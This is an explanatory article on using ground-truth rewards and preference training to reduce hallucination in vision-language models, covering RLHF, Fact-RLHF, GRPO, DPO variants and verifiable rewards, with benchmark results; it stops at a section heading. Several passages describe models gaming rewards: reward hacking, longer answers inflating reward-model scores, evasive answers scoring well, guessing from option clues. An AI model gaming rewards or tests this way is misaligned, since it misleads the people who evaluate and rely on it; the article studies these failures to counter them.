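# Rewards based on ground truth for reducing hallucination in multimodal models

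## What is hallucination in a multimodal model, and what does it mean to reward accuracy?

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text as input. People use these models to describe photographs, read charts and draft reports on medical scans. Their answers are usually fluent but often include false details, such as a clock on a bare wall. Researchers call a statement a hallucination when the image or established fact does not support it.

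One remedy is to fine-tune the model with a reward, which is a number computed for each answer. The reward is higher when the answer agrees with something known to be true, such as a caption written by a person, an answer key, a list of the objects in the picture or a radiologist's report. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, but whether it also makes the model more accurate depends on what the reward measures.

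### How the model produces an answer

A typical vision-language model consists of a vision encoder, a language model and an alignment network between them (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*). The encoder turns the picture into vectors, and the alignment network maps these into a form that the language model can process alongside words. Developers first train the encoder and the language model separately, then align them on pairs of images and captions, and finally fine-tune the whole model on images with questions and example answers.

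The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the notation of Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, the probability of the next token is

$$p(y_t \mid v, q, y_{<t}; \theta) = \mathrm{softmax}(\ell_t)$$

where $v$ is the image, $q$ the question, $y_{<t}$ the tokens written so far and $\theta$ the model's parameters. The vector $\ell_t$ holds one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The program draws a token, appends it and repeats until it draws the token that ends the answer.

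This formula doesn't require a token to depend on the image. After the words "on the kitchen counter stands a", the text alone makes "toaster" likely. Li and colleagues found signs of this in four early models. Roughly half of the objects the models invented were among the ten most common in MSCOCO, the photograph collection used for most of their fine-tuning data. In pictures with a dining table, more than half of the invented objects were among the ten that most often appear with dining tables.

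The same model may be more accurate when asked about an object directly. Chen and colleagues give the example of LLaVA-1.5, a widely studied open model, which described a clock on a wall that had none, then correctly answered "No" when asked whether the image contained a clock. They repeated this with 500 captions and deleted each invented object that the model, when asked, said was absent. The share of captions with an invented object fell from 49.0% to 36.0%. But they only asked about objects already known to be invented, so the test doesn't show how many real objects the model would also have said were absent.

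### Contradicting the image and contradicting the world

*A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) divides hallucinations into two types. A faithfulness hallucination contradicts the picture. It may concern an object (apples described as peaches), an attribute (the wrong colour for a clock) or the scene as a whole (one object described as being to the right of another when it is to the left). A factuality hallucination contradicts what people know about the world, as when a model identifies the Louvre as the Egyptian pyramids. The survey's medical example, a model that takes lungs with COVID-19 for healthy ones, fits this second type less well, since anyone trained to read the X-ray can see the disease in it.

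Factual errors are clearest when the model has read the picture correctly. Another survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), treats these cases as a separate category, in which the description is right but the information attached to it is false. For example, an answer might recognise the Louvre but misdate its glass pyramid. A reward designer can use a complete list of what a photograph contains to catch an invented toaster, but needs a source outside the image to check the date.

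The most common test in this field covers only the first type, and only for objects. Li and colleagues introduced POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which asks yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) describes the usual version as using 500 MSCOCO photographs with six questions each, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are not. The absent objects are random, the most frequent in the collection, or, in the "adversarial" variant, those that most often appear together with what is in the picture.

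POPE's main score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes"). A model that always answers "yes" still scores 66.7%. In 2023 an early LLaVA, which said "yes" to 95% of the questions in the random variant, scored 68.65%. Other tests grade free-form text. CHAIR counts the objects that a caption mentions but the picture does not contain, and MMHal-Bench uses a language model to rate open-ended answers for hallucination.

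### Why imitation teaches guessing

Supervised fine-tuning, the standard way to teach a model to answer questions about images, shows it an image, a question and a written answer $y^*$, and adjusts the parameters to reduce

$$-\sum_t \log p(y^*_t \mid v, q, y^*_{<t}; \theta).$$

Training treats every token of the written answer as correct, whether or not the model could have got it from the image. Suppose the annotators mention a toaster in three of every ten kitchen photographs, but the toasters are too small for the vision encoder to register, so the model can't tell which kitchens have one. The loss is lowest when the model gives "toaster" a probability of 30% in every kitchen. A model trained this way will mention a toaster in about three kitchens in ten, regardless of which ones have a toaster.

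Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) argued early on, in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, that training a model to imitate human-written answers teaches it to speculate, because the people who write the answers cannot know what the model perceives. They credit John Schulman with the argument.

Later experiments support this, at least for small models. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on detailed descriptions of up to 10,000 images, written by a stronger model, Qwen3-VL-8B. On POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions, Qwen scores 88.91% and LLaVA scored 85.87% before fine-tuning. Every fine-tuned version scored lower than the original LLaVA, and more data lowered the score further. Free descriptions also got worse on a separate benchmark, AMBER, which suggests that the training did more than make the model worse at yes/no questions.

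A cleaner test is to remove only the details that the model cannot make out. Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Visual Gap*, turned each training caption into questions, asked the model each question several times, and had a language model edit out the details it kept getting wrong. In one caption, "three limousines" became "vehicles". When they fine-tuned LLaVA-7B on human captions edited this way, annotators judged 17.1% of its statements false, compared with 33.4% with the original captions. But the model's descriptions also shrank from 109 words to 55, and their coverage, the share of relevant true content they mention, fell from 48.1% to 31.8%.

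Supervised fine-tuning still helps. Sun and colleagues raised LLaVA-7B from 76.0% to 82.7% on POPE just by adding human-annotated yes/no questions, multiple-choice questions and captions to its training data. But the model learns only from text that others wrote, so nothing in the training marks its own mistakes as wrong, such as mentioning a toaster that isn't in the image.

### Training by reward

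Reinforcement learning starts from the model's own answers. The model in training is called the policy, written $\pi_\theta$, and one answer sampled from it is a rollout. Each rollout gets a reward $r$. Sun and colleagues write the goal of training, for an image $I$ and a prompt $x$, in a form equivalent to

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(I,x)\sim D,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid I,x)}\big[r(I,x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{(I,x)\sim D}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid I,x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}}(\cdot\mid I,x)\big)\big].$$

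The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{init}}$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this drift. It is zero when two policies give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities become more different. Every reward is an imperfect measure of answer quality, so without the penalty a policy may find answers that score well without being any better, which is known as reward hacking.

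The best policy under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{init}}(y\mid I,x)\,e^{r/\beta}$. It reweights answers that the starting model could already produce, so an answer that starts with probability zero stays at zero.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski et al., 2017) introduced PPO, which makes better-than-expected answers more likely and worse ones less likely. It also removes the incentive to change any probability by more than a set fraction, such as 20%, in one round of updates. For language models, PPO normally needs a second network, called the value model, which is about as large as the policy and learns to predict the expected score.

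Most of the recent work uses a cheaper relative, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. GRPO drops the value model and compares each answer with others to the same question. From a frozen copy of the current policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, it samples a group of $G$ answers $o_1,\dots,o_G$, scores them, and gives each an advantage:

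$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

All tokens in an answer share that answer's advantage. For each token $t$ of answer $i$, the policy is scored on the quantity below, and training maximises its average, taken first over the tokens of an answer, then over the answers in the group and over the questions:

$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

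Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of the token under the policy being updated divided by its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually the starting model. The clipping, which comes from PPO, removes any further gain from making a token in a good answer more than $1+\varepsilon$ times as likely as before, or a token in a bad answer less than $1-\varepsilon$ times as likely. Images require almost no change to this objective. *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) only adds the image's tokens to what the policy conditions on.

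If only the first answer in a group of four to "How many chairs are there?" is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a population standard deviation of 0.433. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. This gives 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 for the right answer and −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58 for each wrong one. The update therefore makes the first answer more likely and the other three less likely, with a third as much weight on each wrong answer as on the right one.

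If all four answers had been wrong, every advantage would be zero and the policy would have learned nothing from the question. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that with right-or-wrong rewards, the size of the update is proportional to the group's standard deviation, $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$ for $k$ right answers out of $G$. The update is largest when half the answers are right. By the paper's formula, a policy that is right a quarter of the time gets all the answers right or all of them wrong in 32% of groups of four and 10% of groups of eight. Two common variants differ from GRPO in how they treat the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by it, and DAPO discards groups where it is zero.

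Fractional rewards for descriptions seldom tie, but dividing by their standard deviation can magnify tiny differences between them. Rewards of 0.81, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.80 produce the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0, so a little noise in the grading can push the policy as hard as the difference between right and wrong.

In *DeepSeekMath*, which studied text-only mathematics, reinforcement learning made the majority answer across samples correct more often, but it did not raise the chance that at least one of many samples was correct. If this result carries over to images, a reward can teach a model to stop mentioning a toaster it has no evidence for, but will do much less to help it report a cat that its vision encoder doesn't detect.

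### What the reward compares

The objective above has a reward of the form r(image, question, answer). Computing it requires judging from the image whether the answer is true. The reward often comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer, and this network can misread an image just as the policy can. Sun and colleagues built their reward model from the same fine-tuned model as the policy and found that it sometimes missed the policy's hallucinations.

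Rewards based on ground truth add a reference as a fourth input, giving r(image, question, answer, reference). *Beyond Where to Look* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest case, for questions with a definite answer. A program extracts the final answer and returns 1 if it is equivalent to the answer key and 0 if not, so no one has to look at the image again. However, the program doesn't check the rest of the rollout, so a wrong description of the image that happens to end in the right answer still gets the full reward.

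Ground truth is what is true of the image, as far as annotators have established it. A reference is a text or set of labels used in place of the ground truth, and it can be incomplete, wrong or produced by another model.

Labels used as ground truth can be wrong, even for questions as simple as whether a picture contains a motorcycle. POPE asks such questions and takes its answers from the MSCOCO labels. Neuhaus and Hein had two people relabel all 500 images and found that 9.3% of the "yes" answers were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous. The original annotators had labeled a scooter as a motorcycle, for example, and parsley as broccoli. Only 1.7% of the "no" answers were wrong, because the annotators had missed something barely visible, such as a person behind glass. Another 4.3% were ambiguous, for example because a teddy bear may or may not count as a "bear". On the corrected labels,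 the model that had ranked first of 17 dropped to tenth.

Such errors matter more as models get stronger. *DASH* (2025) checked the 137 questions on which POPE had marked a "yes" from the model PaliGemma as wrong, and found that 31 were ambiguous. Bad labels make a ranking of models less reliable in an evaluation, but when used as a reward they train the model to give wrong answers. A policy gets 0 for correctly saying there is no motorcycle and 1 for saying there is one.

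Free descriptions make the gap wider, because no caption mentions everything. Take a photograph that shows a kettle, two chairs and a cat, with a reference caption that mentions only the kettle and the chairs. The prompt asks for a description, and the policy produces three:

| Answer | What it names | True of the photograph | Found in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Kettle, chairs, cat | All three | Kettle, chairs |
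| B | Kettle, chairs, toaster | Kettle, chairs | Kettle, chairs |
| C | "A kitchen." | Yes, but it names no object | Nothing to look up |

If the reward is the share of named objects that appear in the reference, answers A and B both get two thirds, because the reference mentions neither the cat nor the toaster. Answer C names no objects, so its share is zero divided by zero, and whoever writes the reward has to choose a value. If a description without false objects counts as perfect, C gets 1. The GRPO advantages for A, B and C are then −0.71, −0.71 and 1.41, and training moves the policy towards "A kitchen." and away from the only answer that is both complete and correct. If C gets 0 instead, the signs flip, and training reinforces mentioning the cat and the toaster equally.

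## How can ground truth improve training on human preferences?

Anyone who looks at the kitchen photograph can tell that answer A, which mentions the cat, is better than answer B, which mentions a toaster, whatever the reference caption leaves out. Developers can collect thousands of such comparisons and train a reward model to predict them. But the reward model scores new answers without human help, and it can misread the image too. Some researchers therefore give the reward model a reference along with the image. Others drop the reward model and use references to build the pairs of answers that the policy learns from.

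### Showing captions to the reward model

In 2023, Sun and colleagues were the first to train a vision-language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers had previously used on text-only models. They took 10,000 conversations about images, sampled new final answers from their fine-tuned LLaVA, and had crowdworkers compare the answers in pairs, at a total cost of about $3,000. They instructed the crowdworkers to choose the answer with fewer hallucinations and to consider helpfulness only to break ties.

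The reward model is a copy of the fine-tuned model with a new output layer that produces a single number, $r_\phi$. Training adjusts its parameters $\phi$ to reduce

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(I,x,y_w)-r_\phi(I,x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the worker preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference in scores into a probability. If the preferred answer scores 1.2 and the other 0.2, the model predicts the worker's choice with 73% confidence and the loss is 0.31. With the scores the other way round, the loss is 1.31. Only the difference counts, so the reward model learns to rank answers and not to count false statements.

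When the reward model can't detect the toaster, it can reduce this loss only by learning features that correlate with the preferred answers, such as their length or tone. Developers of text-only models usually respond to a weak reward model by collecting fresh comparisons of the latest policy's answers. Sun and colleagues considered this too expensive, and saw no guarantee that more comparisons would help a model that perceives images poorly.

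An alternative, Factually Augmented RLHF (Fact-RLHF), adds text about the image to the reward model's input, so the reward model can check for an object such as a toaster partly by reading. For photographs from MSCOCO, the text is five human-written captions. For questions from A-OKVQA, a multiple-choice dataset, it is three rationales in which annotators explained the right answer. The reward model gets this text both during its own training and when it scores rollouts, but the policy never gets it.

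The captions are no more complete than any other reference, but a trained reward model can treat them more flexibly than a fixed rule can. The workers judged answers by the photograph. If they preferred an answer that mentioned a cat missing from all five captions, the reward model learns from that comparison that an object can be in the photograph without being in the captions.

Fact-RLHF also adds two reward terms that a program computes. The first gives 2 points for a correct choice on multiple-choice and yes/no questions and nothing for a wrong one. The second is the answer's length in tokens, divided by a maximum of 896 and multiplied by a coefficient. The coefficient is −10 for general questions and −40 for detailed descriptions, so a description of 200 tokens loses 8.9 points and one of 100 tokens loses 4.5. For questions that call for complex reasoning, the coefficient is +2.5, so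 longer answers score slightly higher.

### What the first experiment measured

Sun and colleagues built a benchmark, MMHal-Bench, to test the result. Its 96 open-ended questions cover eight kinds of error, such as counting and spatial relations, and twelve kinds of object. They wrote the questions to make an early 13B LLaVA hallucinate. GPT-4 rates each answer from 0 to 6, and a rating of 3 or more means no hallucination. GPT-4 accepted only text at the time, so it worked from a list of the objects in the image and an answer written by a person. In a check on two models, its judgments of whether an answer contained a hallucination matched human judgments 94% of the time.

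LLaVA-Bench measures general quality by having GPT-4 rate an answer relative to one from text-only GPT-4. MMBench consists of multiple-choice questions. All rows below are for a 7B policy.

| Training | Reward model | MMHal-Bench | LLaVA-Bench | POPE (F1) | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | None | 1.8 | 86.3 | 82.7 | 52.1 |
| Plain RLHF | 7B | 1.8 | 87.8 | 82.7 | 50.8 |
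| Plain RLHF | 13B | 1.8 | 93.4 | 82.7 | 48.9 |
| Fact-RLHF | 13B | 2.1 | 94.1 | 81.5 | 51.4 |

Plain RLHF raised GPT-4's ratings of the answers but did not improve results on the hallucination benchmark, even with a larger reward model. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the policy writing longer answers, which the reward model scored higher. Fact-RLHF raised the MMHal-Bench score from 1.8 to 2.1, and the LLaVA-Bench score from 93.4 to 94.1.

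Fact-RLHF did better than plain RLHF on this benchmark, but the experiment doesn't show how much the ground truth contributed. Besides the captions, Fact-RLHF added points for correct choices and a length term, and the ablation has no run with the captions alone. If plain RLHF went wrong because its answers were longer, a length penalty might have fixed much of the problem without any captions.

Fact-RLHF also may not have reduced hallucination at all. In the detailed results, the 7B model hallucinated on 67% of the questions after supervised fine-tuning and 68% after Fact-RLHF, a difference of about one answer in 96. For the 13B model, the rate rose from 55% to 57%. The average rating can rise even if the number of answers with hallucinations doesn't fall, because GPT-4 also gives credit for being informative. The 7B model's rating rose by a full point on questions that compare objects and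 fell by a quarter of a point on questions about objects that aren't there.

Sun and colleagues warned that short or evasive answers can score well on their benchmark, MMHal-Bench. An uninformative answer without a hallucination gets a 3, and the best model in their paper averaged 2.53, so a model that replied "I can't tell" to every question could have come first. They recommended using the benchmark together with LLaVA-Bench, where evasive answers lose points.

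The drop on POPE from 82.7 to 81.5 is consistent with the model becoming more cautious. The model answered "yes" to 41.8% of the questions, down from 47.1% after supervised fine-tuning. Accuracy rose slightly on the two harder variants and fell on the random one.

In a smaller experiment comparing rewards with imitation, Sun and colleagues used the Fact-RLHF reward model to remove 30%, 50% or 70% of LLaVA's training conversations, then fine-tuned a model on the rest. LLaVA-Bench scores were between 81.2 and 81.8, compared with 81.0 with all the data, and scores on the other benchmarks barely changed. They suggest this is because the filtered data still contained no negative feedback on the model's own hallucinations, but say the reward model may also have been too weak to filter well.

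### Learning from pairs without a reward model

Most later work on preferences avoids the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a policy can learn from pairs directly. Their method, DPO, takes the rule that the best policy reweights the starting model's answers by $e^{r/\beta}$ and solves it for the reward. With $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ as the starting model, this gives

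$$r(I,x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid I,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid I,x)}+\beta\log Z(I,x).$$

The last term is hard to compute, since $Z$ is a sum over all possible answers. But it is the same for every answer to a given prompt, and the reward model's loss uses only the difference between two rewards, so it cancels. Putting this expression into that loss gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid I,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid I,x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid I,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid I,x)}\right)\right].$$

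The implicit reward $\hat r=\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ measures how much more likely training has made an answer, so it is zero for every answer at the start. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one. The difference in implicit reward is 0.14, and the loss on that pair falls from 0.69 to 0.63. Each update raises the probability of the better answer and lowers that of the worse one, with a weight of $\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)$. This weight starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the difference in implicit reward grows.

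With DPO, ground truth is used only before training, to construct pairs of better and worse answers, because no rollouts are scored during training. The better answer may be the reference itself or a corrected version of the model's own answer, while the worse one contains a hallucination.

The loss also depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can fall while the better answer becomes less likely, provided the worse one drops faster. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) saw this and added a term that penalises any fall in the better answer's probability. Without the term, their 7B model got stuck repeating itself in 6.7% of descriptions, compared with 0.6% with it.

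### Three ways of building the pairs

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) built an early version called HA-DPO in *Beyond Hallucinations*. They had a model describe 2,000 images from Visual Genome, a collection in which annotators had described many separate regions of each image. GPT-4 compared each of the model's descriptions with the annotations and corrected what it judged to be hallucinated. Each preference pair used the corrected description as the better answer and the original as the worse one.

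In these pairs, the corrected text read like GPT-4 and the original like a much smaller model, so the policy could reduce its loss by copying GPT-4's style without learning anything about the image. When Zhao and colleagues trained on such pairs, the model eventually lost the ability to answer questions and repeated the same word or sentence. They solved this by having GPT-4 rewrite both texts in each pair, with three rewrites for each image, and added about 10,000 pairs in question-and-answer form.

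The annotations caused a second problem because they were incomplete. When Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 judge sentences using the annotations alone, 11% of the sentences it marked as hallucinated were correct. Adding facts written by hand cut this to 2%. They describe adding such facts only for the 200 test images, so about one in nine "errors" in the training pairs may have been true.

The training raised the POPE accuracy of MiniGPT-4, an early open model, from 51.1% to 86.1%. But before this training, MiniGPT-4 answered "yes" to 98.7% of the questions, and much of the gain came from correcting this bias. In detailed descriptions, the share of sentences with a hallucination fell only from 47.3% to 44.4%. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, which did not have this bias, POPE accuracy rose by less than a percentage point, and the share of sentences with a hallucination fell from 36.7% to 34.0%.

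Other groups report conflicting effects of HA-DPO on the same LLaVA. On AMBER, a benchmark that checks descriptions against annotated objects, Yang and colleagues found that HA-DPO raised the hallucination rate from 34.7% to 35.6%. Nam and Jeong (2026), in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, report that the rate fell from 36.8% to 30.9%. HA-DPO also lowered LLaVA's score on the reasoning part of MME, a general benchmark, from 356 to 314. *DA-DPO* (2026) describes such losses as common when developers apply plain DPO to existing preference pairs.

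HA-DPO starts with a model's errors and corrects them. *RE-ALIGN* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead starts with a good answer and turns it into a plausible error, using retrieval, which other methods use to check facts. An advanced vision-language model writes the good answer, and the method blanks out the objects, attributes and relations in it. The method then finds the most similar picture among the training images, and a model fills in the blanks based on that picture. For example, if the good answer is "a kettle, two chairs and a cat" and the most similar picture shows a kitchen with a toaster, the worse answer might be "a kettle, two chairs and a toaster". If a text-similarity check finds the worse answer too close to the original, the method tries the next picture.

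Xing and colleagues also use the retrieved image in an additional DPO loss, which keeps the answer the same and changes the image. This loss trains the policy to make the good answer more likely with the right image than with the similar, retrieved one. A policy that ignores the image can't reduce it.

The gains on POPE were small. LLaVA-1.5-7B went from 88.1 to 88.7 on the random variant and from 85.10 to 85.16 on the adversarial one. The newer LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B improved more, from 88.8 to 90.6 and from 86.4 to 87.0. Plain DPO on the same pairs, without the image term, changed every POPE score by less than 0.2 points, so most of the benefit on this benchmark came from the contrast between images and little from the retrieved errors. No person or annotation checked the "good" answers, so they are only as accurate as the model that wrote them.

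*Groc-PO*, the newest of the three methods, returns to human corrections. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Groc-PO*, argue that wrong conclusions often begin with a misread object, and that a preference between final answers gives little direct guidance about that earlier mistake. They took 5,733 images from RLHF-V, a collection in which people had corrected models' answers, and built three linked pairs for each:

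1. The policy lists the objects and their attributes. GPT-4o writes and checks the better list, and simple rules insert errors to make the worse one.
2. The policy describes the scene or answers a question about it. Both answers come from RLHF-V, so the better one is a human correction.
3. The policy answers a harder question that requires reasoning. GPT-4o writes the better answer and LLaVA itself the worse one.

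The prompt at each step includes the good answers from earlier steps. Three doctoral students audited about 12% of the better answers. The loss gives the three steps weights of 1, 1.25 and 1.5, and further increases the weight of pairs the policy doesn't yet distinguish.

With LLaVA-1.5-7B, the MMHal-Bench score rose from 2.01 to 2.76 and the share of answers with a hallucination fell from 61% to 47%. The paper's plain DPO baseline reached a score of 2.14 and a hallucination rate of 58%. On the stronger Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the hallucination rate fell from 40% to 32%, compared with 38% for plain DPO.

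These results depend heavily on the loss. On Zheng and colleagues' own data, the plain DPO loss scored only 2.24, with 60% of answers containing hallucinations, so better references alone did little. Changing the step weights to 1, 1.5 and 2 lowered the score from 2.76 to 2.40 and affected the verdict on about eight of MMHal-Bench's 96 questions. The advantage is smaller on AMBER, with a hallucination rate of 25.2% against 27.3% for plain DPO. The comparison doesn't report coverage, so part of the improvement could come from answers that describe less.

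### When the pairs don't match the model

The main objection to training on prepared pairs is that the dataset is fixed, while mistakes differ between models and change as a model trains. If LLaVA tends to add toasters to its descriptions of kitchens, a pair whose worse answer mentions a microwave does little to stop it. Yang and colleagues extend this objection to the better answer. They call an answer on-policy if the starting model would produce it with more than negligible probability, and off-policy otherwise. A correction by GPT-4V may be accurate but off-policy, because LLaVA would almost never write it.

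DPO has trouble learning corrected answers that the starting model is very unlikely to write, because its updates shrink too early. Suppose the starting model gives a corrected description of 100 tokens a probability of $e^{-200}$, compared with about $e^{-50}$ for its own descriptions of that length. With $\beta=0.1$, the weight on the pair drops from 0.5 to 0.1 once the ratio between the two answers' probabilities has grown by a factor of $e^{22}$, or several billion. Even if that growth came entirely from raising the corrected answer's probability, it would reach only $e^{-178}$. The loss would then be small, but the policy would still almost never write the correction. Yang and colleagues found that DPO hardly changed the average log probability of the tokens in 200 heavily corrected answers.

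Their remedy, OPA-DPO, makes the model more likely to produce the corrections before DPO begins. They sampled the model's answers to 4,800 prompts and had GPT-4V correct the wrong sentences with as few changes as possible, using a reference answer. Then they fine-tuned the model on the references and corrections, and ran DPO on the fine-tuned model. Rafailov and colleagues had already given similar advice for pairs that come from an unavailable model, recommending fine-tuning on the preferred answers before DPO.

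The AMBER results for LLaVA-1.5-7B show what each step contributes:

| Training | Descriptions with a hallucination | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 51.6% |
| Fine-tuning on references and corrections | 23.2% | 52.8% |
| DPO without that fine-tuning | 22.6% | 48.0% |
| Both | 11.6% | 47.9% |

DPO alone removed about a third of the hallucinations, so Yang and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that learning from off-policy answers is nearly impossible with DPO. A model can learn from a correction it would never write word for word, because the same parameters also determine its other answers. Still, the preparatory fine-tuning halved the remaining hallucination rate without reducing coverage. Coverage fell with DPO, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out ambiguous details.

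The fine-tuning step lowered accuracy on yes/no questions, from 84.9% to 82.5% on the adversarial part of POPE. Accuracy fell similarly when the same LLaVA imitated descriptions by Qwen3-VL-8B. Imitation therefore still has drawbacks here, even though these corrections stayed close to the model's own words.

Nam and Jeong ran a more direct test by changing who writes the answers and keeping everything else the same. Their method gives the writer a list of objects as a hint. To make the list, the policy captions the image several times, an image generator generates a picture from each caption, and a judge (Qwen2.5-VL-72B) identifies which objects the pictures share with the original. The writer then produces several descriptions using the hint, and the judge selects the best and the worst as a preference pair.

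Before training, LLaVA-1.5-7B averaged 25.2 on five measures of hallucination from two benchmarks (lower is better). Training on descriptions that LLaVA wrote itself with a hint reduced the average to 3.7, compared with between 11.2 and 16.0 for descriptions written by stronger models. LLaVA's own descriptions still gave 7.1 without the hint, so using its own descriptions helped more than the hint did. This is good evidence for the on-policy argument, but the average doesn't include coverage, and the judge used no human reference.

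When both answers are sampled from the policy, they can share an error. If every description of the kitchen includes the toaster, the better answer contains it too, and the policy learns nothing about the toaster from the pair. Yang and colleagues make this point about RLAIF-V, an earlier method that samples both answers this way, and give it as a reason such methods need a lot of data. A human or GPT-4V correction can remove an error that all the samples share, but it moves the text away from what the policy would write.

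*IRIS* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) relies most on the policy. After a round of supervised fine-tuning on reference answers, the model samples several answers to each prompt and ranks them by implicit reward, without an outside judge. An answer loses points if training has raised its probability more without the image than with it, which suggests that the answer comes from language habits. This catches a toaster that the model would mention for any picture of a kitchen. But if the model mistakes a bread bin for a toaster, the image itself makes the error more likely, and the ranking has no independent source to reveal it.

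Even on-policy pairs go out of date during training, because they come from the policy as it was before training. *IRIS* therefore samples new pairs in every round. PPO and GRPO score new rollouts throughout training, so they penalise the errors the model currently makes. This requires a reward that a program can compute for answers no annotator has seen.

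## What happens when the reward checks a short answer?

A reward based on ground truth is easiest to compute when the question has one short, correct answer. A program compares the model's final answer with the correct one and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Training with this kind of reward is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and it usually uses GRPO or a close variant.

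*Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) describes the usual set-up, in which the policy writes out its reasoning and then puts its final answer in a box for a program to extract.

The matching rule depends on the task. The program compares numbers for counting, letters for multiple choice, and strings for reading text in an image. To locate an object, the policy writes the coordinates of a box. The program divides the area this box shares with the annotator's box by the total area the two cover, and typically returns 1 if the result is above a cutoff such as one half. Developers can combine many such tasks in one training run. For *Vero*, Sarch, Cai and colleagues (2026) collected 600,000 examples from 59 datasets and gave each type of answer its own reward rule.

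These rewards raise accuracy a lot in some areas, but less on tests of hallucination. In *Attend to Evidence*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO and a 1/0 reward, and its average over eleven benchmarks rose from 61.8 to 69.9. Its score on the vision-centred part of the mathematics benchmark MathVerse rose from 36.6 to 62.6. Its scores on hallucination tests rose less, from 85.9 to 87.6 on POPE and from 52.9 to 55.6 on HallusionBench, which uses misleading images and questions.

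### Clues in the answer options

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to check, but a policy that can't determine the answer still guesses correctly a quarter of the time when there are four options. In a group of eight rollouts, the chance that at least one guess is right is $1-0.75^8$, or 90%. GRPO then reinforces that rollout, including whatever reasoning came before the guess.

The effects of rewarding blind guesses largely cancel out over many questions, because the correct letter keeps changing. But the options can contain consistent clues. If the correct option tends to be the longest or the most specific, training will reinforce choosing such options whatever the image shows.

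*Beyond Multiple Choice* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the options in multiple-choice questions give clues to the answer and that training on them encourages guessing. In an example from the paper, a model rules out the wrong options for false reasons, picks the right letter and gets the full reward. The proposed remedy, ReVeL (Rewrite and Verify by LLM), turns multiple-choice questions into open ones. It sorts the questions by type of answer, then rewrites the questions and checks the answers differently for each type.

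They converted 20,000 multiple-choice questions into open questions and used them to train Qwen2.5-VL models with GRPO. These models matched models trained on the original questions on multiple-choice benchmarks and scored about six percentage points higher on open questions. Some of this gain may come from practice with the open format.

*Beyond Multiple Choice* also reports that models score up to 20 points higher on multiple-choice benchmarks than on open-ended versions of the same questions. Leaked clues may not explain all of this gap, because guessing also raises multiple-choice scores. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses blindly among four options on the rest would score 70%.

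Removing the answer options doesn't help if a policy can guess the answer from the question alone, as with "What colour is the banana?" *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) calls such tasks "shortcut-accessible". It also reports that long training on real images that updates the vision encoder too can weaken a model's ability to locate and read things in a picture, even while its benchmark gains persist. The paper proposes choosing questions that require visual evidence and that the model is able to learn. An audit of the base model before training measures how much the image helps and how learnable the task is.

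### Right answers from wrong descriptions

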